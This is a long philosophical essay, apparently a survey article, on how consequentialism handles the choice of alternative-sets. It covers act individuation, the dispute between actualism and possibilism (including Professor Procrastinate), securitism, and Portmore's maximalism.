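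Sinnott-Armstrong can't make this reply, because he thinks we should suspend judgment about which alternatives are relevant. He reads "this act is wrong" as "this act is wrong compared with the relevant alternatives", and declines to say whether there are any. So he can say that burning the house down is wrong compared with baking cookies, but he can neither assert nor deny that it is simply wrong. This is a serious drawback of avoiding Bergström's question, although someone who always states the comparison may seldom notice it.

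Such a theory can help someone decide what to do, even without giving a plain yes or no. Sinnott-Armstrong imagines a potential donor who asks whether to give $1,000. The contrastivist answers that she should give $1,000 rather than $100, and should not give $1,000 rather than $10,000. He admits that she may find this disappointing. But contrastivists who have worked on the problem usually assume a single ranking of the options that stays the same across comparisons, so if one option beats a second and the second beats a third, the first beats the third. On that assumption, the donor can work out that giving $10,000 would do the most good of the three.

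The walker ought to stay at home rather than walk, and she ought to walk and talk rather than stay at home. Both claims follow from the same ranking, but she can't act on both, because walking and talking is a way of walking. The donor didn't have this problem because her three amounts excluded one another.

She could choose the highest-ranked option and go out and talk. That may be good advice, but it means deciding by the more detailed set, and contrastivism gives her no reason to prefer that set. If she decides by the two-member set instead, she stays at home. A contrastivist can then tell her that it was right to stay at home rather than walk, and wrong to stay at home rather than walk and talk, but she already knew both.

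A less skeptical contrastivist could say that one special set of alternatives determines what someone *really* ought to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests four candidates, which can overlap: an act and its omission, every possibility open to the agent, the most finely divided set, and the set that makes all the morally relevant distinctions. But for the walker, staying at home is obligatory relative to the act and its omission, and wrong relative to the most finely divided set. To choose between these sets, the contrastivist needs the criterion that Bergström was looking for.

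Sinnott-Armstrong's better defense is that much of moral life is a matter of degree. If a millionaire gives $1,000, we can criticize her more than a similar millionaire who gives $10,000 and less than one who gives $100, without deciding whether her gift was permissible. This seems right about praise and blame, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to avoid acting wrongly. She can't tell whether staying at home would be wrong until she knows which alternatives to compare it with.

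## When two descriptions pick out one act

The problem of alternatives might shrink if different descriptions can refer to the same act. If walking and walking in silence are one act, for example, there should be fewer acts to compare. Philosophers of action have several theories of when two descriptions pick out one act, though they developed them mainly to explain causation and intention.

### One event under several descriptions

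Someone flips a switch, turns on the light, and so alerts a burglar she didn't know was there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Donald Davidson held that such a person performs one action, a movement of her body, which can be described as "flipping the switch", "turning on the light" or "alerting the burglar". Elizabeth Anscombe took the same view of a man who works a lever, pumps poisoned water into a house and poisons the people inside. Both held that an act can be intentional under one description but not under another, as when the woman intentionally flips the switch but unintentionally alerts the burglar.

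On the coarse-grained view, two descriptions can pick out one act. Anscombe compared opponents of this view to someone who thinks that the man who wrote *David Copperfield* and the man who wrote *Bleak House* must be different men.

The view needs a rule for when two descriptions pick out the same event. Baron-Schmitt (2020), in *Doing*, reports that Davidson accepted two such rules over the years. At first he held that events are the same if and only if they have the same causes and the same effects. W. V. O. Quine persuaded him that this was circular, since causes and effects are themselves events that we would need to tell apart. Davidson then adopted Quine's rule, on which events are the same if and only if they occupy the same region of space and time. But a ball can rotate and heat up at the same time, and on Quine's rule the rotation and the heating are the same event. For acts, Davidson's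 handling of examples is a better guide than either rule. If someone does one thing entirely by doing another, Davidson counts one act.

The hardest cases for this view involve a delay. Pietroski's (1998) example in *Actions, Adjuncts, and Agency* is the assassination of Abraham Lincoln. John Wilkes Booth pulled a trigger in Ford's Theatre and thereby shot Lincoln, who died the next day in a boarding house across the street. If the killing was the pulling of the trigger, Booth killed Lincoln in the theatre, on the day before Lincoln died. Davidson answers that Booth had by then done everything he needed to do. Lincoln would still have died if Booth had dropped dead after firing. Anscombe suggested that such claims sound odd without being false, like "a man married his widow". He did marry her, although she wasn't yet a widow.

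Pietroski also raises a problem from Davidson's own account of grammar. To explain why "Booth shot Lincoln with a pistol" entails "Booth shot Lincoln", Davidson read the longer sentence as "there was an event that was a shooting of Lincoln by Booth, and it was with a pistol". Dropping the last clause leaves the shorter sentence. But Booth pulled the trigger with his finger, not with a pistol. If the pulling and the shooting are one event, that event both was and wasn't with a pistol. A defender could reply that whether "with a pistol" applies depends on how the event is described, just as an ant can be big for an ant but small for an animal. Pietroski reasonably finds this analogy strained.

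### One act for each property

On the fine-grained view of Jaegwon Kim and Alvin Goldman, the pulling and the shooting were never the same event. Kim picks out each event by a thing, a property and a time, and gives this identity condition:

[A, P, t] = [B, Q, t′] if and only if A = B, P = Q and t = t′.

Flipping a switch and alerting a burglar are different properties, so on Kim's view the woman performed at least two acts. The view also allows fine causal distinctions. In Baron-Schmitt's example, Agatha has been working on her temper, and she replies politely when Ben shouts at her. His shout caused her to reply, but it didn't cause her to reply *politely*, which was her own achievement. This is hard to explain if her reply and her polite reply were the same act, but Kim can treat them as two acts and say that the shout caused only the first.

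The difficulty for the fine-grained view is the number of acts it implies. If Anscombe's man pumps water at noon while smiling, he pumps, he pumps at noon and he pumps while smiling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts three pumpings on this view. If his pumping occurred at noon, it also seems safe to infer that his pumping was his pumping at noon, but the view blocks this inference.

Baron-Schmitt argues that Kim's "events" are something like facts or true propositions, not events. Kim's identity condition matches a standard one for propositions, and Kim admitted that his events were "factlike". "Agatha replied" and "Agatha replied politely" are two propositions even if Agatha replied only once. Baron-Schmitt keeps Kim's triples but lets one event correspond to many of them. On this view, Agatha gives a single reply, which is a case of both replying and replying politely.

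### Acts with other acts as parts

Judith Jarvis Thomson and others hold that some acts are parts of larger ones. Pietroski develops the idea with a line of dominoes. The fall of the first domino is part of the toppling of the whole line and causes the rest of it. He says that an event D *grounds* an event E if D is a part of E and causes every part of E that isn't also a part of D. A single event in Booth grounds both the pulling of the trigger and the shooting. These are still two events, because events are the same only if they have the same parts, and the shooting includes the flight of the bullet while the pulling doesn't. Pietroski reserves the word "action" for Booth's own contribution, which he takes to be Booth's trying to do something, so he counts several events but only one action.

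If Booth's killing of Lincoln includes Lincoln's death as a part, it presumably lasted until the next day, when Lincoln died. If Booth had died in the theatre, the killing would have continued after his own death, which is at least as odd as a killing that ends before the victim dies.

Fine (2022), in *Acts and Embodiment*, avoids this by distinguishing two ways of being a part. On his view, an act such as a killing consists of a *basis*, which is usually a simpler act, and a *gloss*, which is a property of that act. Two such acts are the same if and only if they have the same basis and the same gloss. If Smith shoots Jones on Tuesday and Jones dies on Wednesday, the killing is the shooting under the description of being a killing. The killing takes its time and place from its basis, so it happens on Tuesday. Jones's death is part of the killing only through the gloss, and Fine holds that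 an event need not still be going on when something in its gloss occurs.

This seems to get the timing right while keeping the shooting and the killing distinct, but it is less definite about how many acts there are. Fine accepts that there may be no fact about whether Smith's act of killing is the same as his act of killing *Jones*, since that depends on how specific a gloss we have in mind. David Charles attributes a different intermediate view to Aristotle, on which actions are sorted by the capacities they exercise. Moving one's hands and moving them quickly exercise one capacity and so are one action, while poisoning someone exercises other capacities. But then we need a way to count capacities without first counting actions.

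### Counting wrong acts

Suppose it was wrong for the woman to flip the switch, because the police were waiting in the dark and the light gave the burglar time to escape. On the coarse-grained view, she performed one wrong act. On the fine-grained view, she performed several, although the burglar still escaped only once. She flipped the switch, turned on the light and alerted the burglar, and we can lengthen the list by mentioning which hand she used.

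These acts must all have the same outcome, because the outcome of any act she performed is everything that is the case. A consequentialist therefore shouldn't measure how badly someone behaved by counting her wrong acts. The total depends on which theory of events we accept, and on the fine-grained view we can raise it by adding detail to our description of what she did. The gap between the actual outcome and the best one available to her is a better measure, because it is the same on every theory of act identity.

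Suppose the woman needed the light to find her medicine and could have closed the shutters first. Let her actual conduct have a value of 1, sitting in the dark 0, and turning on the light behind closed shutters 3. Suppose also that if she hadn't alerted the burglar, she would have turned on the light behind closed shutters. Flipping the switch is then better than not flipping it (1 against 0), while alerting the burglar is worse than not alerting him (1 against 3). If these are two acts, one can be right and the other wrong. If they are one act, as the coarse-grained view holds, they should need only one verdict, but we still have to decide whether to compare the act with not flipping the switch or with not alerting the burglar.

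### Acts that nobody performs

Every case of the puzzle involves an act that the person doesn't perform. All the acts she does perform have the same outcome, so an act and one of its versions can differ in outcome only if she leaves at least one of them undone. In the cookie example, the undone act was opening the bag and eating just one.

An unperformed act isn't an event. It occupies no region of space and time, and as Hájek pointed out, it has no consequences. So we can't use either of Davidson's identity conditions to determine whether two unperformed acts are the same.

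Jennifer Hornsby's *Action and aberration* distinguishes the things people do from particular events. Raising one's arm is something any number of people can do, any number of times, so it can't be a particular event. The event is someone's raising of her arm on some occasion, and we are asking about such events when we ask whether there was one act or two. An agent chooses between things to do, or types of act. If we add the agent and the time to a type of act, we get a proposition, such as that she walks at noon.

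Bergström distinguished generic actions, such as walking, from particular ones, and meant his theory to apply to the latter. According to Hołówka, he took a particular action to be a person's causing a change at a time. This is close to Kim's triple of a thing, a property and a time. We can name a person, a change and a time even if the person never causes the change, so Bergström's particular actions don't have to be events that occur. Most of them can't be, because the agent performs only one member of any alternative-set. So "particular" here has to mean tied to one agent and one occasion.

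Kim also sometimes wrote of "merely possible events", in which the thing doesn't have the property at the time. Baron-Schmitt counts this as further evidence that Kim was describing propositions rather than events. That is an objection to Kim's theory as an account of events such as shouts and shootings, but a consequentialist needs items of this kind, which exist whether or not anyone acts on them.

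Types and propositions can differ in specificity even when a single event would make both true. A terrier is also a dog, and there is only one animal, but "terrier" is still more specific than "dog". For acts, we can represent each option by the set of fully specific courses of action that would count as doing it. Suppose an agent can walk in silence (*s*), walk and talk (*t*) or not walk (*n*). Then:

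- walking is {*s*, *t*};
- walking in silence is {*s*};
- walking and talking is {*t*};
- not walking is {*n*}.

One option is a version of another if its set is contained in the other's. Brown (2018) likewise orders acts by implication in *Maximalism and the structure of acts*. Not walking needs no special treatment as an omission because, as Gustafsson notes, following Jeremy Bentham, whether an act is negative depends on how we describe it. For example, getting drunk is the same as not staying sober.

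An alternative-set then divides the three courses of action into groups that don't overlap. Walking and not walking divide them into {*s*, *t*} and {*n*}. For an actualist, the value of {*s*, *t*} is the value of whichever course the agent would take if she walked, so it can differ from the value of {*t*}. None of this requires a view about whether her walk and her silent walk would be one event or two.

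### Merging the walk with the silent walk

In the earlier example, the values were 3 for walking and talking, 2 for not walking and 1 for walking in silence. The agent would be silent if she walked, so a coarse-grained theorist might say that "walking" and "walking in silence" pick out one act, with a value of 1.

Even if we grant this, she could still walk and talk. Not walking is better than the merged act and worse than walking and talking, so whether it is obligatory or wrong still depends on whether walking and talking belongs in the comparison. We can't also treat walking as the same act as walking and talking, because then walking in silence would be the same act as walking and talking, and she can't do both. The fine-grained view doesn't help either. On that view there are two acts with a value of 1, but we still have no reason to compare not walking with one set of alternatives rather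 than another.

A cleverer argument from the merger restricts "walking" to the silent walk. Walking and not walking are then not jointly exhaustive, because she could avoid both by walking and talking, so Bergström's exhaustiveness condition rules out that pair. The set that lists all three courses of action remains, and relative to it not walking is wrong. But this works only by changing what "walking" means. If she had walked and talked, she would have walked. Someone who wonders whether she should go for a walk is asking about {*s*, *t*}, and together with not walking, that option covers everything she could do.

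On Fine's account, Smith's act of shooting was only contingently a killing, since that same act could have occurred without killing anyone, whereas his act of killing could not have. Similarly, suppose the agent walks in silence, but that same walk could have included a conversation. Walking and talking would then be another way for the same act to have gone, not a rival act. We would still have to decide whether to judge the walk by its actual outcome, with a value of 1, or by the outcome it could have had, with a value of 3. Actualists and possibilists disagree about this.

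Tännsjö's proposal to judge only particular acts that someone performs faces a similar limit. If she stays at home, we judge that particular act, however many true descriptions it has. But the act is wrong only if she could have done something better instead. She performed none of the alternatives, so we still need to know how specifically to describe them.

In an interview with Simon Knutsson half a century after his book, Bergström still held that there are no criteria for picking out the relevant set of alternatives. He asked what the alternatives had been to his coming to their meeting that day, a question that arose even though both men knew which event he meant.

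## What the agent would do and what the agent could do

Actualists value the walk at 1, because the agent would be silent, and possibilists value it at 3, because she could talk. The definitions below follow van Someren Greve (2012), in *Objective Consequentialism and Avoidable Imperfections*:

- **Actualism:** an agent ought to do an act if and only if the outcome it would have is better than the outcome that any alternative would have.
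- **Possibilism:** an agent ought to do an act if and only if the best outcome it could have is better than the best outcome that any alternative could have.

"Could" covers only what lies within the agent's control, so a possibilist doesn't value a bet on a coin toss as if the agent could make the coin land heads.

Suppose again that each option is a set of fully specific courses of action. An actualist values an option by the course the agent would take, while a possibilist values it by the best course in the set. A fully specific option contains only one course, so the two views can disagree only about the value of less specific options.

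### Professor Procrastinate

Holly Smith, then writing as Holly Goldman, introduced the standard example in 1978. A graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk. If the professor accepts and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer. If she accepts and writes nothing, the student will get no offer. The professor can write the comments, but if she accepted, she would not write them. In his version, Gustafsson gives the three courses of action the values 3, 2 and 1.

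| Act | Actualist value | Possibilist value |
|---|---|---|
| Accept and write | 3 | 3 |
| Decline | 2 | 2 |
| Accept and not write | 1 | 1 |
| Accept | 1 | 3 |

Actualists compare 1 with 2 and conclude that she ought to decline, while possibilists compare 3 with 2 and conclude that she ought to accept.

Both sides agree that accepting and writing is the best course, and that once she has accepted, she ought to write. They can also agree about what she is able to do, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they disagree about which of those things are morally relevant options. Van Someren Greve notes that the two views might not differ at all if nobody could ever act otherwise than they do.

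Actualists must also decide whether their definition applies to acts of any length. If it does, she ought to decline, because declining is better than accepting (2 against 1), and she also ought to accept and write, because that is better than declining (3 against 2). She can't do both. In 1976 Smith avoided this conflict by working forward in time, asking first which of the acts immediately open to the agent would turn out best, and only then what she ought to do next. On this view she ought to decline, and accepting and writing is ruled out because it begins with a step she ought not to take. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter (1986) kept both obligations and held that each is relative to its own set of options, so they had to deny that "ought" distributes over conjunction.

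### The argument for actualism

If Procrastinate accepts, the student will end up with no job offer, which is the worst of the three results. It seems strange for a consequentialist to say that Procrastinate ought to bring this about. The objection is harder to dismiss when more is at stake. Cohen and Timmerman describe a guest who would get drunk if she accepted a wedding invitation, whatever she resolved beforehand, and would then kill three pedestrians while driving home. Under possibilism she ought to accept because she could stay sober, and this would be true even if she would kill thirty.

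Christopher Woodard offers a case in which only the agent's own interests are at stake. Smith, a nervous flyer, would benefit most from buying a plane ticket and taking the flight. But if he bought the ticket, he wouldn't board, and he would lose the money. This seems clearly relevant to whether he should buy it. If it matters here, we need a reason to ignore similar facts when other people's interests are at stake.

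Possibilists usually reply by distinguishing unconditional from conditional obligations. Procrastinate unconditionally ought to accept, because she ought to accept and write, but *given that* she won't write, she ought to decline. This softens the view, but she still has an unconditional obligation to accept, and accepting would lead to the worst result.

Another argument for actualism appeals to advice. A friend who knows Procrastinate well should tell her to decline, which suggests that she ought to decline. Fred Feldman answers that giving advice is itself an act with consequences. If a contrary child always does the opposite of what we say, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we shouldn't tell him to turn right, even though he ought to. This seems to me a good answer. The argument for actualism from the bad result is stronger, because it doesn't depend on what anyone should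 say.

### The argument for possibilism

Possibilism preserves inheritance, so Zellner's contradiction doesn't arise. Suppose *X* is obligatory and entails *Y*. Every course of action that includes *X* also includes *Y*, so the best course that includes *Y* is at least as good as the best course that includes *X*. Anything that excludes *Y* also excludes *X*, and is therefore worse than *X*. So *Y* is better than everything that excludes it, and is also obligatory.

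Van Someren Greve argues for possibilism's verdict from what agents have reason to do. Applied to Procrastinate, the argument is:

1. If she ought to decline, she has most reason to decline.
2. She has most reason to bring about the best state of affairs that she is able to bring about.
3. Declining doesn't bring about that state, since she is able to accept and write.
4. So she doesn't have most reason to decline, and it is not the case that she ought to.

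An actualist can reject step 2 and say that reasons depend on how the outcomes of the agent's acts compare. Van Someren Greve replies that this view adds something to the basic consequentialist idea that what matters is how good the world is. I doubt that this reply settles the matter, because how good the world will be if she accepts depends on what she will do afterwards, and someone who cares only about how good the world is has no obvious reason to ignore that.

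The main objection to actualism is that it lets people escape obligations through their own bad character. Under actualism, a conscientious professor in the same position ought to accept, while Procrastinate ought to decline only because she would neglect the work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more extreme case, in which a murderer can easily refrain from killing anyone today or tomorrow. If he kills nobody today, he will kill ten people tomorrow, but if he kills one person today, he will kill nobody tomorrow. Actualism implies that he ought to kill one person today.

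Jackson and Pargetter can add that he also ought to kill nobody on either day, relative to the larger set of options. That makes the verdict less shocking, but he is still obligated to kill someone when he could kill nobody.

Possibilism can also excuse bad character. In a case by Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson, Andy can spend the evening playing video games or reading Peter Singer, a philosopher who argues for giving to charity. He could donate tomorrow after either evening, and the two courses would be equally good because he finds philosophy tedious. But he would donate only if he read Singer. Possibilism permits him to play video games because he could still donate, even though he wouldn't, whereas actualism requires him to read Singer.

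### What the agent can ensure now

An actualist might instead reject step 3 of van Someren Greve's argument. When the request arrives, Procrastinate can only accept or decline. The writing comes later, so perhaps accepting and writing isn't yet something she can do. Van Someren Greve tests this reply with another of Smith's examples, in which everything happens at once.

Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck. Changing lanes is illegal and would disrupt traffic, especially if she didn't accelerate.

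| What Jones does | Value |
|---|---|
| Stays in lane and doesn't accelerate | 4 |
| Changes lanes and accelerates | 3 |
| Changes lanes and doesn't accelerate | 2 |
| Stays in lane and accelerates, hitting the truck | 1 |

Jones is going to change lanes without accelerating. Suppose that she would change lanes whether or not she accelerated, and would not accelerate whether or not she changed lanes. Staying in lane would then be better than changing lanes (4 against 2), and accelerating better than not accelerating (3 against 2). If we judge each act by what she would do along with it, she ought to stay in lane and she ought to accelerate, but if she did both, she would hit the truck.

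Smith concluded that we shouldn't hold fixed what Jones is freely doing at that moment. Jones ought to stay in lane without accelerating, and she can do so. Van Someren Greve infers that we shouldn't hold fixed what an agent will freely do later either, unless someone can explain the difference. One possible explanation is that Jones controls both her lane and whether she accelerates at that moment, while Procrastinate may be unable to settle today whether she will write next week.

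Cohen and Timmerman (2016) argue in *Actualism Has Control Issues* that control is what matters. A doctor, Suzy, can cure her patient completely with two shots of one drug, or partially with two shots of another. Any other combination kills him. She will in fact give him nothing. If she gave the first shot of the complete cure, she would not give the second, but if she started the partial cure, she would finish it.

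Actualists conclude that she ought to start the partial cure. They ignore that she won't give a first shot, because she could give one. But they hold fixed that she wouldn't finish the complete cure, although she could do that too. If she has the same control over both shots at the outset, treating them differently looks arbitrary. To avoid this, Cohen and Timmerman ask which courses she would carry out if she formed the right intentions now. She ought to give the complete cure if it is among them, and the partial cure otherwise.

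Views of this kind are forms of *securitism*. A course of action is securable for an agent if something she can do immediately, such as forming an intention, would lead her to carry out the whole course. Securitists compare only securable courses, and in the most common version, the moral status of a less specific act depends on the courses that include it. Douglas Portmore adds a condition about the agent's state of mind. Suppose a man would eat a healthy dinner at six only if at two he formed the irrational belief that his life depended on it. Portmore denies that the man is obligated at two to eat the healthy dinner, because doing so would require a belief he ought not to hold.

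Portmore's view divides Professor Procrastinate into two cases:

- **She can't now ensure that she will write.** Whatever she resolves today, she will put the work off. Accepting and writing isn't an option for her, so she must choose between declining, worth 2, and accepting without writing, worth 1. She ought to decline.
- **She can now ensure that she will write.** If she resolved today to accept and write, she would do it. She just isn't going to resolve that, perhaps because she plans to make a false promise. Accepting and writing is an option worth 3, so she ought to accept.

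This helps with the problem of alternatives. Gustafsson points out that if the agent's present control extends only to accepting and declining, these are her only voluntary acts now. There is then no more detailed set of alternatives, so every way of choosing an alternative-set gives the same result. If her control also extends to the writing, she can accept and write or accept and not write, and her choice has the same structure as the choice about the walk. The puzzle of conflicting sets is therefore about what an agent would do with control she already has.

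Svedberg and Tännsjö (2017), in *Consequentialism and Free Will*, give a related account of ability, on which an agent could have done something else if and only if some decision would have led her to do it. Philosophers have generally rejected this as an account of what "could have" means, but Svedberg and Tännsjö argue that the standard objections fail when the phrase is used in a consequentialist criterion of right action. If the relevant decisions are those a professor could make when the request arrives, and none of them would lead her to write, then she could not have accepted and written.

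### Obligations that change when followed

Securitism handles Jones well, but it still lets people escape obligations through bad character if that character is hard enough to change. On this view, the professor ought to accept if she could overcome her procrastination today, but she ought to decline if she couldn't, even if writing the comments would be easy once the time came.

Jacob Ross noticed another difficulty, which he called the nonratifiability problem. Cohen and Timmerman illustrate it with Alice, who can attend a wedding or go home. If she attended the wedding, she would get drunk, which has a value of −20. At home she could do research, worth 15, or play video games, worth 5. Nothing she could decide now would lead her to do the research. Her best securable course is therefore to go home and play video games, so securitism implies that she now ought to do that. But once she is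 at home, she can ensure that she does research, so she ought to do that instead. Her obligation to play video games disappears before she can fulfill it, although she has done nothing wrong in the meantime.

Cohen and Timmerman think this is a serious defect. Suppose Alice is fully rational and foresees all of it. She can't rationally decide now to play video games this evening if she knows that she will then have decisive reason not to. So it seems securitists must either say that she ought to make a decision she can't make, or give a strange account of how her obligations depend on one another.

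A securitist could say that Alice's present obligation is only to go home. Cohen and Timmerman object that the value of going home depends on her playing video games afterwards. This objection doesn't seem decisive to me, because the value of an act often depends on events that nobody is obliged to bring about. Alice could treat what she will do that evening as something to predict when she decides whether to go home.

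Cohen and Timmerman favor *hybridism*, which separates two kinds of "ought". An agent is morally obligated to follow the best course she can perform over time, as possibilists say, but she has most practical reason to do the best of what is under her present control. If Procrastinate can't now ensure that she will write, she is morally obligated to accept, but has most practical reason to decline. Her moral obligation to write would remain after she accepted, so hybridists avoid the nonratifiability problem. They also avoid excusing her because of her bad character.

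The drawback is that it can be true that someone ought, in the practical sense, to act wrongly to prevent something worse. Procrastinate should decline, in the practical sense, even though declining is wrong. That may describe her predicament accurately. But if she were determined never to do anything wrong, she would accept, and the student would get no offer. The original objection to possibilism therefore still applies to anyone who acts only on the moral "ought".

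### Why the choice of set doesn't matter under possibilism

Gustafsson's result, that permissibility doesn't vary between alternative-sets under possibilism, has a short proof if we can rank all the courses of action open to the agent and at least one is best. Let *M* be the value of a best course, and let *X* be a member of some alternative-set.

1. The set is exhaustive, so every course open to the agent counts as doing some member of it. At least one member therefore includes a best course.
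2. A possibilist values each member by its best course, so that member has the value *M*. No member has a higher value.
3. *X* is permissible relative to the set if and only if no other member has a higher value, which means that *X* must have the value *M*.
4. *X* has the value *M* if and only if at least one best course counts as doing *X*.
5. Whether a best course counts as doing *X* doesn't depend on the other members of the set. So if *X* is permissible relative to one alternative-set, it is permissible relative to all the others that contain it.

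Likewise, *X* is obligatory if and only if every best course counts as doing *X*, which doesn't depend on how we divide up the rest.

Suppose that Procrastinate can now ensure that she will write. For a possibilist, accepting then has a value of 3, because that is the value of accepting and writing. Declining is therefore wrong relative to both {accept, decline} and {accept and write, accept and not write, decline}.

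Step 2 fails for actualists. Under actualism, accepting has a value of 1 although it includes a course worth 3, so the best course affects the comparison only if the set lists it separately. Declining is then obligatory relative to the two-member set and wrong relative to the three-member set. An actualist needs a further principle to choose between the sets, such as maximalism, on which we judge only the most specific acts by their outcomes. A possibilist doesn't need one, but must accept that an agent can be obligated to take a step that will lead to the worst result.

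### If there is no fact about what would happen

Actualists evaluate accepting by what Procrastinate would do if she accepted. If there is no fact about what she would do, accepting has no outcome to compare with the outcome of declining. On Hájek's view, there is usually no such fact, as we saw with the trip to the pub.

He calls our inability to act precisely enough to fix a single history "clumsiness", and distinguishes it from the familiar problem of cluelessness about the distant effects of what we do. Suppose God told you that a wonderful future would follow if you reached the pub at one millisecond, and a terrible one if you arrived at the next. You would no longer be clueless, but you still couldn't control your arrival that precisely.

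Perfect control over your own body would not be enough either. Even in a deterministic world, what happens next depends on the state of the whole world, and your arrival is a tiny part of that state.

Possibilists face this problem too. They don't need to know whether Procrastinate would write, since they count the writing as something she can do. But they need a value for accepting and writing, which depends on what would happen afterwards to the student and everyone else. If no act she can choose fixes those events, the best course has no definite outcome either.

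Hájek considers three ways to rescue consequentialism. One is to count only short-term consequences and describe them loosely. If you went to the pub, you would plausibly enjoy the next hour, whichever second you arrived. But suppose a psychopath connects a doomsday device to a fair coin, so that the world ends at once if it lands heads. Before the toss, it isn't true that billions of people would die if he did this, only that they might. A theory that counts only what would happen therefore leaves out the main reason his act is wrong.

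Hájek has more hope for a version that uses objective chances. It calculates an act's expected value from the chance of each possible outcome, given that the agent does the act. These chances can exist even if nobody performs the act. They are also less sensitive to small differences in timing. Hájek compares this to dropping balls through rows of pegs. We can't predict where any one ball will land, but if we release them further to the left, the whole pile will shift to the left. Similarly, we can be almost certain that giving to Oxfam has a higher expected value than going on a killing spree, without knowing how either would turn out.

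The remaining way to rescue consequentialism is to replace chances with the agent's degrees of belief, which makes the theory subjective. Hájek thinks an agent's actual beliefs are too unconstrained to base morality on, even if they obey the laws of probability. A rational agent should also match her degrees of belief to the chances when she knows them, so the same comparisons will often hold whether the theory uses chances or degrees of belief.

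Using chances gives unspecific acts a value again, but it also revives the dispute between actualists and possibilists. If there is a 0.3 chance that Procrastinate would write if she accepted, the same calculation as for the cookies gives accepting an expected value of 1.6, and declining is better. A possibilist will object that whether she writes is up to her, so we shouldn't treat it like a coin toss. On that view, accepting is worth whatever she could expect to achieve by accepting and writing.

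*Probabilism* proposes an alternative to both views, based on an open future, and argues that it can reconcile the conflicting intuitions about such cases. But if accepting is valued at 1.6, the choice of which set of alternatives to use still matters, because declining is better than accepting but worse than accepting and writing.

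## Judging only the most specific acts

Maximalists avoid conflicting verdicts on acts such as declining an invitation, because they no longer judge acts like accepting it by their own outcomes. They apply the consequentialist criterion only to maximal acts and derive the status of every other act from those. The view has two clauses:

- A maximal act is permissible if and only if its outcome is not worse than that of any other maximal act, and this is what makes it permissible.
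- Any other act is permissible if and only if some permissible maximal act entails it, and this is what makes it permissible.

On Gustafsson's definition, an act is maximal if the agent can't combine it with any voluntary act that it doesn't already entail. Suppose the walker from the earlier example has nothing to decide except whether to walk and whether to talk. Her maximal acts are then walking and talking (3), walking in silence (1) and not walking (2), and of these only walking and talking is permissible. Walking is permissible too, because walking and talking entails it, even though she would be silent if she walked. Not walking is wrong, and no second verdict conflicts with this one, because maximalists never compare not walking with walking as such.

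Possibilists reach the same verdicts here, and Portmore treats possibilism as a version of maximalism with a broad account of what an agent's options are. But an actualist can be a maximalist too. Such an actualist evaluates each maximal act by what would happen if the agent did it, including any later acts that the agent can't now control. For example, if Professor Procrastinate can't now ensure that she will write, accepting is itself a bad maximal act.

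Gustafsson traces the view to Bergström's 1966 book, which already describes sets containing only maximally specific acts. Portmore credits the first formulation to a 1978 paper by Holly Smith (published under the name Holly Goldman), although she didn't call the view maximalism. Erik Carlson later argued that, on a reasonable account of alternatives, we can't uphold the simple idea that we ought to choose the act with a better outcome than any alternative. Bykvist (2002) built on Smith's theory to argue that we can uphold it. More recent defenses include Campbell Brown's *Maximalism and the structure of acts* and Portmore's book *Opting for the Best* (2019).

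Bykvist and Gustafsson use the name only for consequentialist theories, but Portmore applies it more widely. For example, a Kantian could test maximal acts against Kant's categorical imperative, which tells us to act only on principles we could will everyone to follow, and derive the status of other acts from the maximal acts that pass. Portmore thinks nearly all existing moral theories need rewriting in this way because they are direct theories, which apply their test of rightness to every option rather than only to maximal ones.

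### Three claims about permission

Portmore's main argument for maximalism turns the earlier contradiction about permissibility into three claims that can't all be true:

- *Tracking.* When no other moral consideration opposes the consequences, an act is permissible if and only if no other option has better consequences.
- *Closure.* If an act is permissible, so is any option it entails.
- *Gap.* In at least one case of this kind, an act with the best consequences entails an act that doesn't have the best consequences.

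The doctor who could inject her patient with a proper dose provides the case that Gap requires. Let the proper dose have a value of 3, not injecting him 2, and the improper dose, which she would give if she injected him, 1. The contradiction then follows in four steps:

1. Injecting the proper dose has the best consequences, so by Tracking it is permissible.
2. She can't inject the proper dose without injecting him, so by Closure injecting him is permissible.
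3. If she injected him, he would die, and not injecting him would be better. So by Tracking, injecting him isn't permissible.
4. Injecting him is therefore both permissible and not permissible.

Gap is hard to deny, because it requires only that the doctor's case be coherent. Portmore defends Closure, like inheritance, by appealing to reasoning from ends to means. He also points out that even Frank Jackson, who with Pargetter had rejected distribution, came to accept part of it, holding by 2014 that someone who ought to raise both arms at the same moment ought to raise the left one. Portmore sees no good reason to accept such inferences only for simultaneous acts.

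That leaves Tracking, whose replacement should imply that the doctor may inject her patient, but not with an improper dose. Maximalists get this result by restricting Tracking to maximal acts. The best maximal acts all include giving the proper dose, which entails injecting him, so injecting him is permissible even though it would turn out badly.

A direct theorist could reach the same verdicts by holding that any act, maximal or not, is permissible if and only if some optimal maximal act entails it. An optimal maximal act passes this test because every act entails itself. Portmore objects that this gives the wrong explanation for maximal acts. The doctor may carry out the best complete course because it is the best, and it seems irrelevant that an optimal course entails it. This objection is reasonable, but it concerns only the explanation, because the two theories permit the same acts.

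We could also try deriving permissions in the opposite direction, from the least specific acts to the more specific ones. Portmore quickly dismisses this approach because it implies that any way of doing a permissible act is permissible. If a father may feed his daughter, it would then follow that he may feed her shards of glass.

The argument depends on Closure. Gustafsson rejects the corresponding principle about obligation, which is called inheritance, and an actualist can reject Closure for the same reason. She would then say that the doctor ought to give the proper dose and that injecting the patient is wrong, since the injection would kill him. Portmore needs a case in which this answer is harder to accept.

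### The two drugs

In another of Portmore's examples, Dr. Singh has a patient, Prasad, with a painful but non-fatal condition. She has two drugs and would inject them at the same moment, drug A with her right hand and B with her left. Together they would cure him, but either one alone would kill him immediately. If she gives him neither, he will become incurable and live in pain.

She has a grudge against him and is going to give him just one drug. So if she gave him either A or B, she wouldn't give him the other. But if she responded properly to her reasons and formed the intention to give him both, she would carry it out.

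It seems that she may give him A and may give him B, since she ought to give him both. But the consequences of giving him A can't explain why this is permissible, because he would die if she did, and the same is true of B. Portmore concludes that each injection is permissible because giving both is permissible. To explain why she may give both, we appeal to a more specific act, such as giving both with sterile needles, and so on until we reach a maximal act whose outcome is best.

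A direct theory that compares each act with everything incompatible with it gives a different result. Giving neither drug is incompatible with giving A and has a better outcome, so giving A is wrong. Giving B is wrong for the same reason, but giving both is obligatory. Nair uses an abstract case with this pattern to show that such a theory can forbid each of two acts while permitting an agent to do both.

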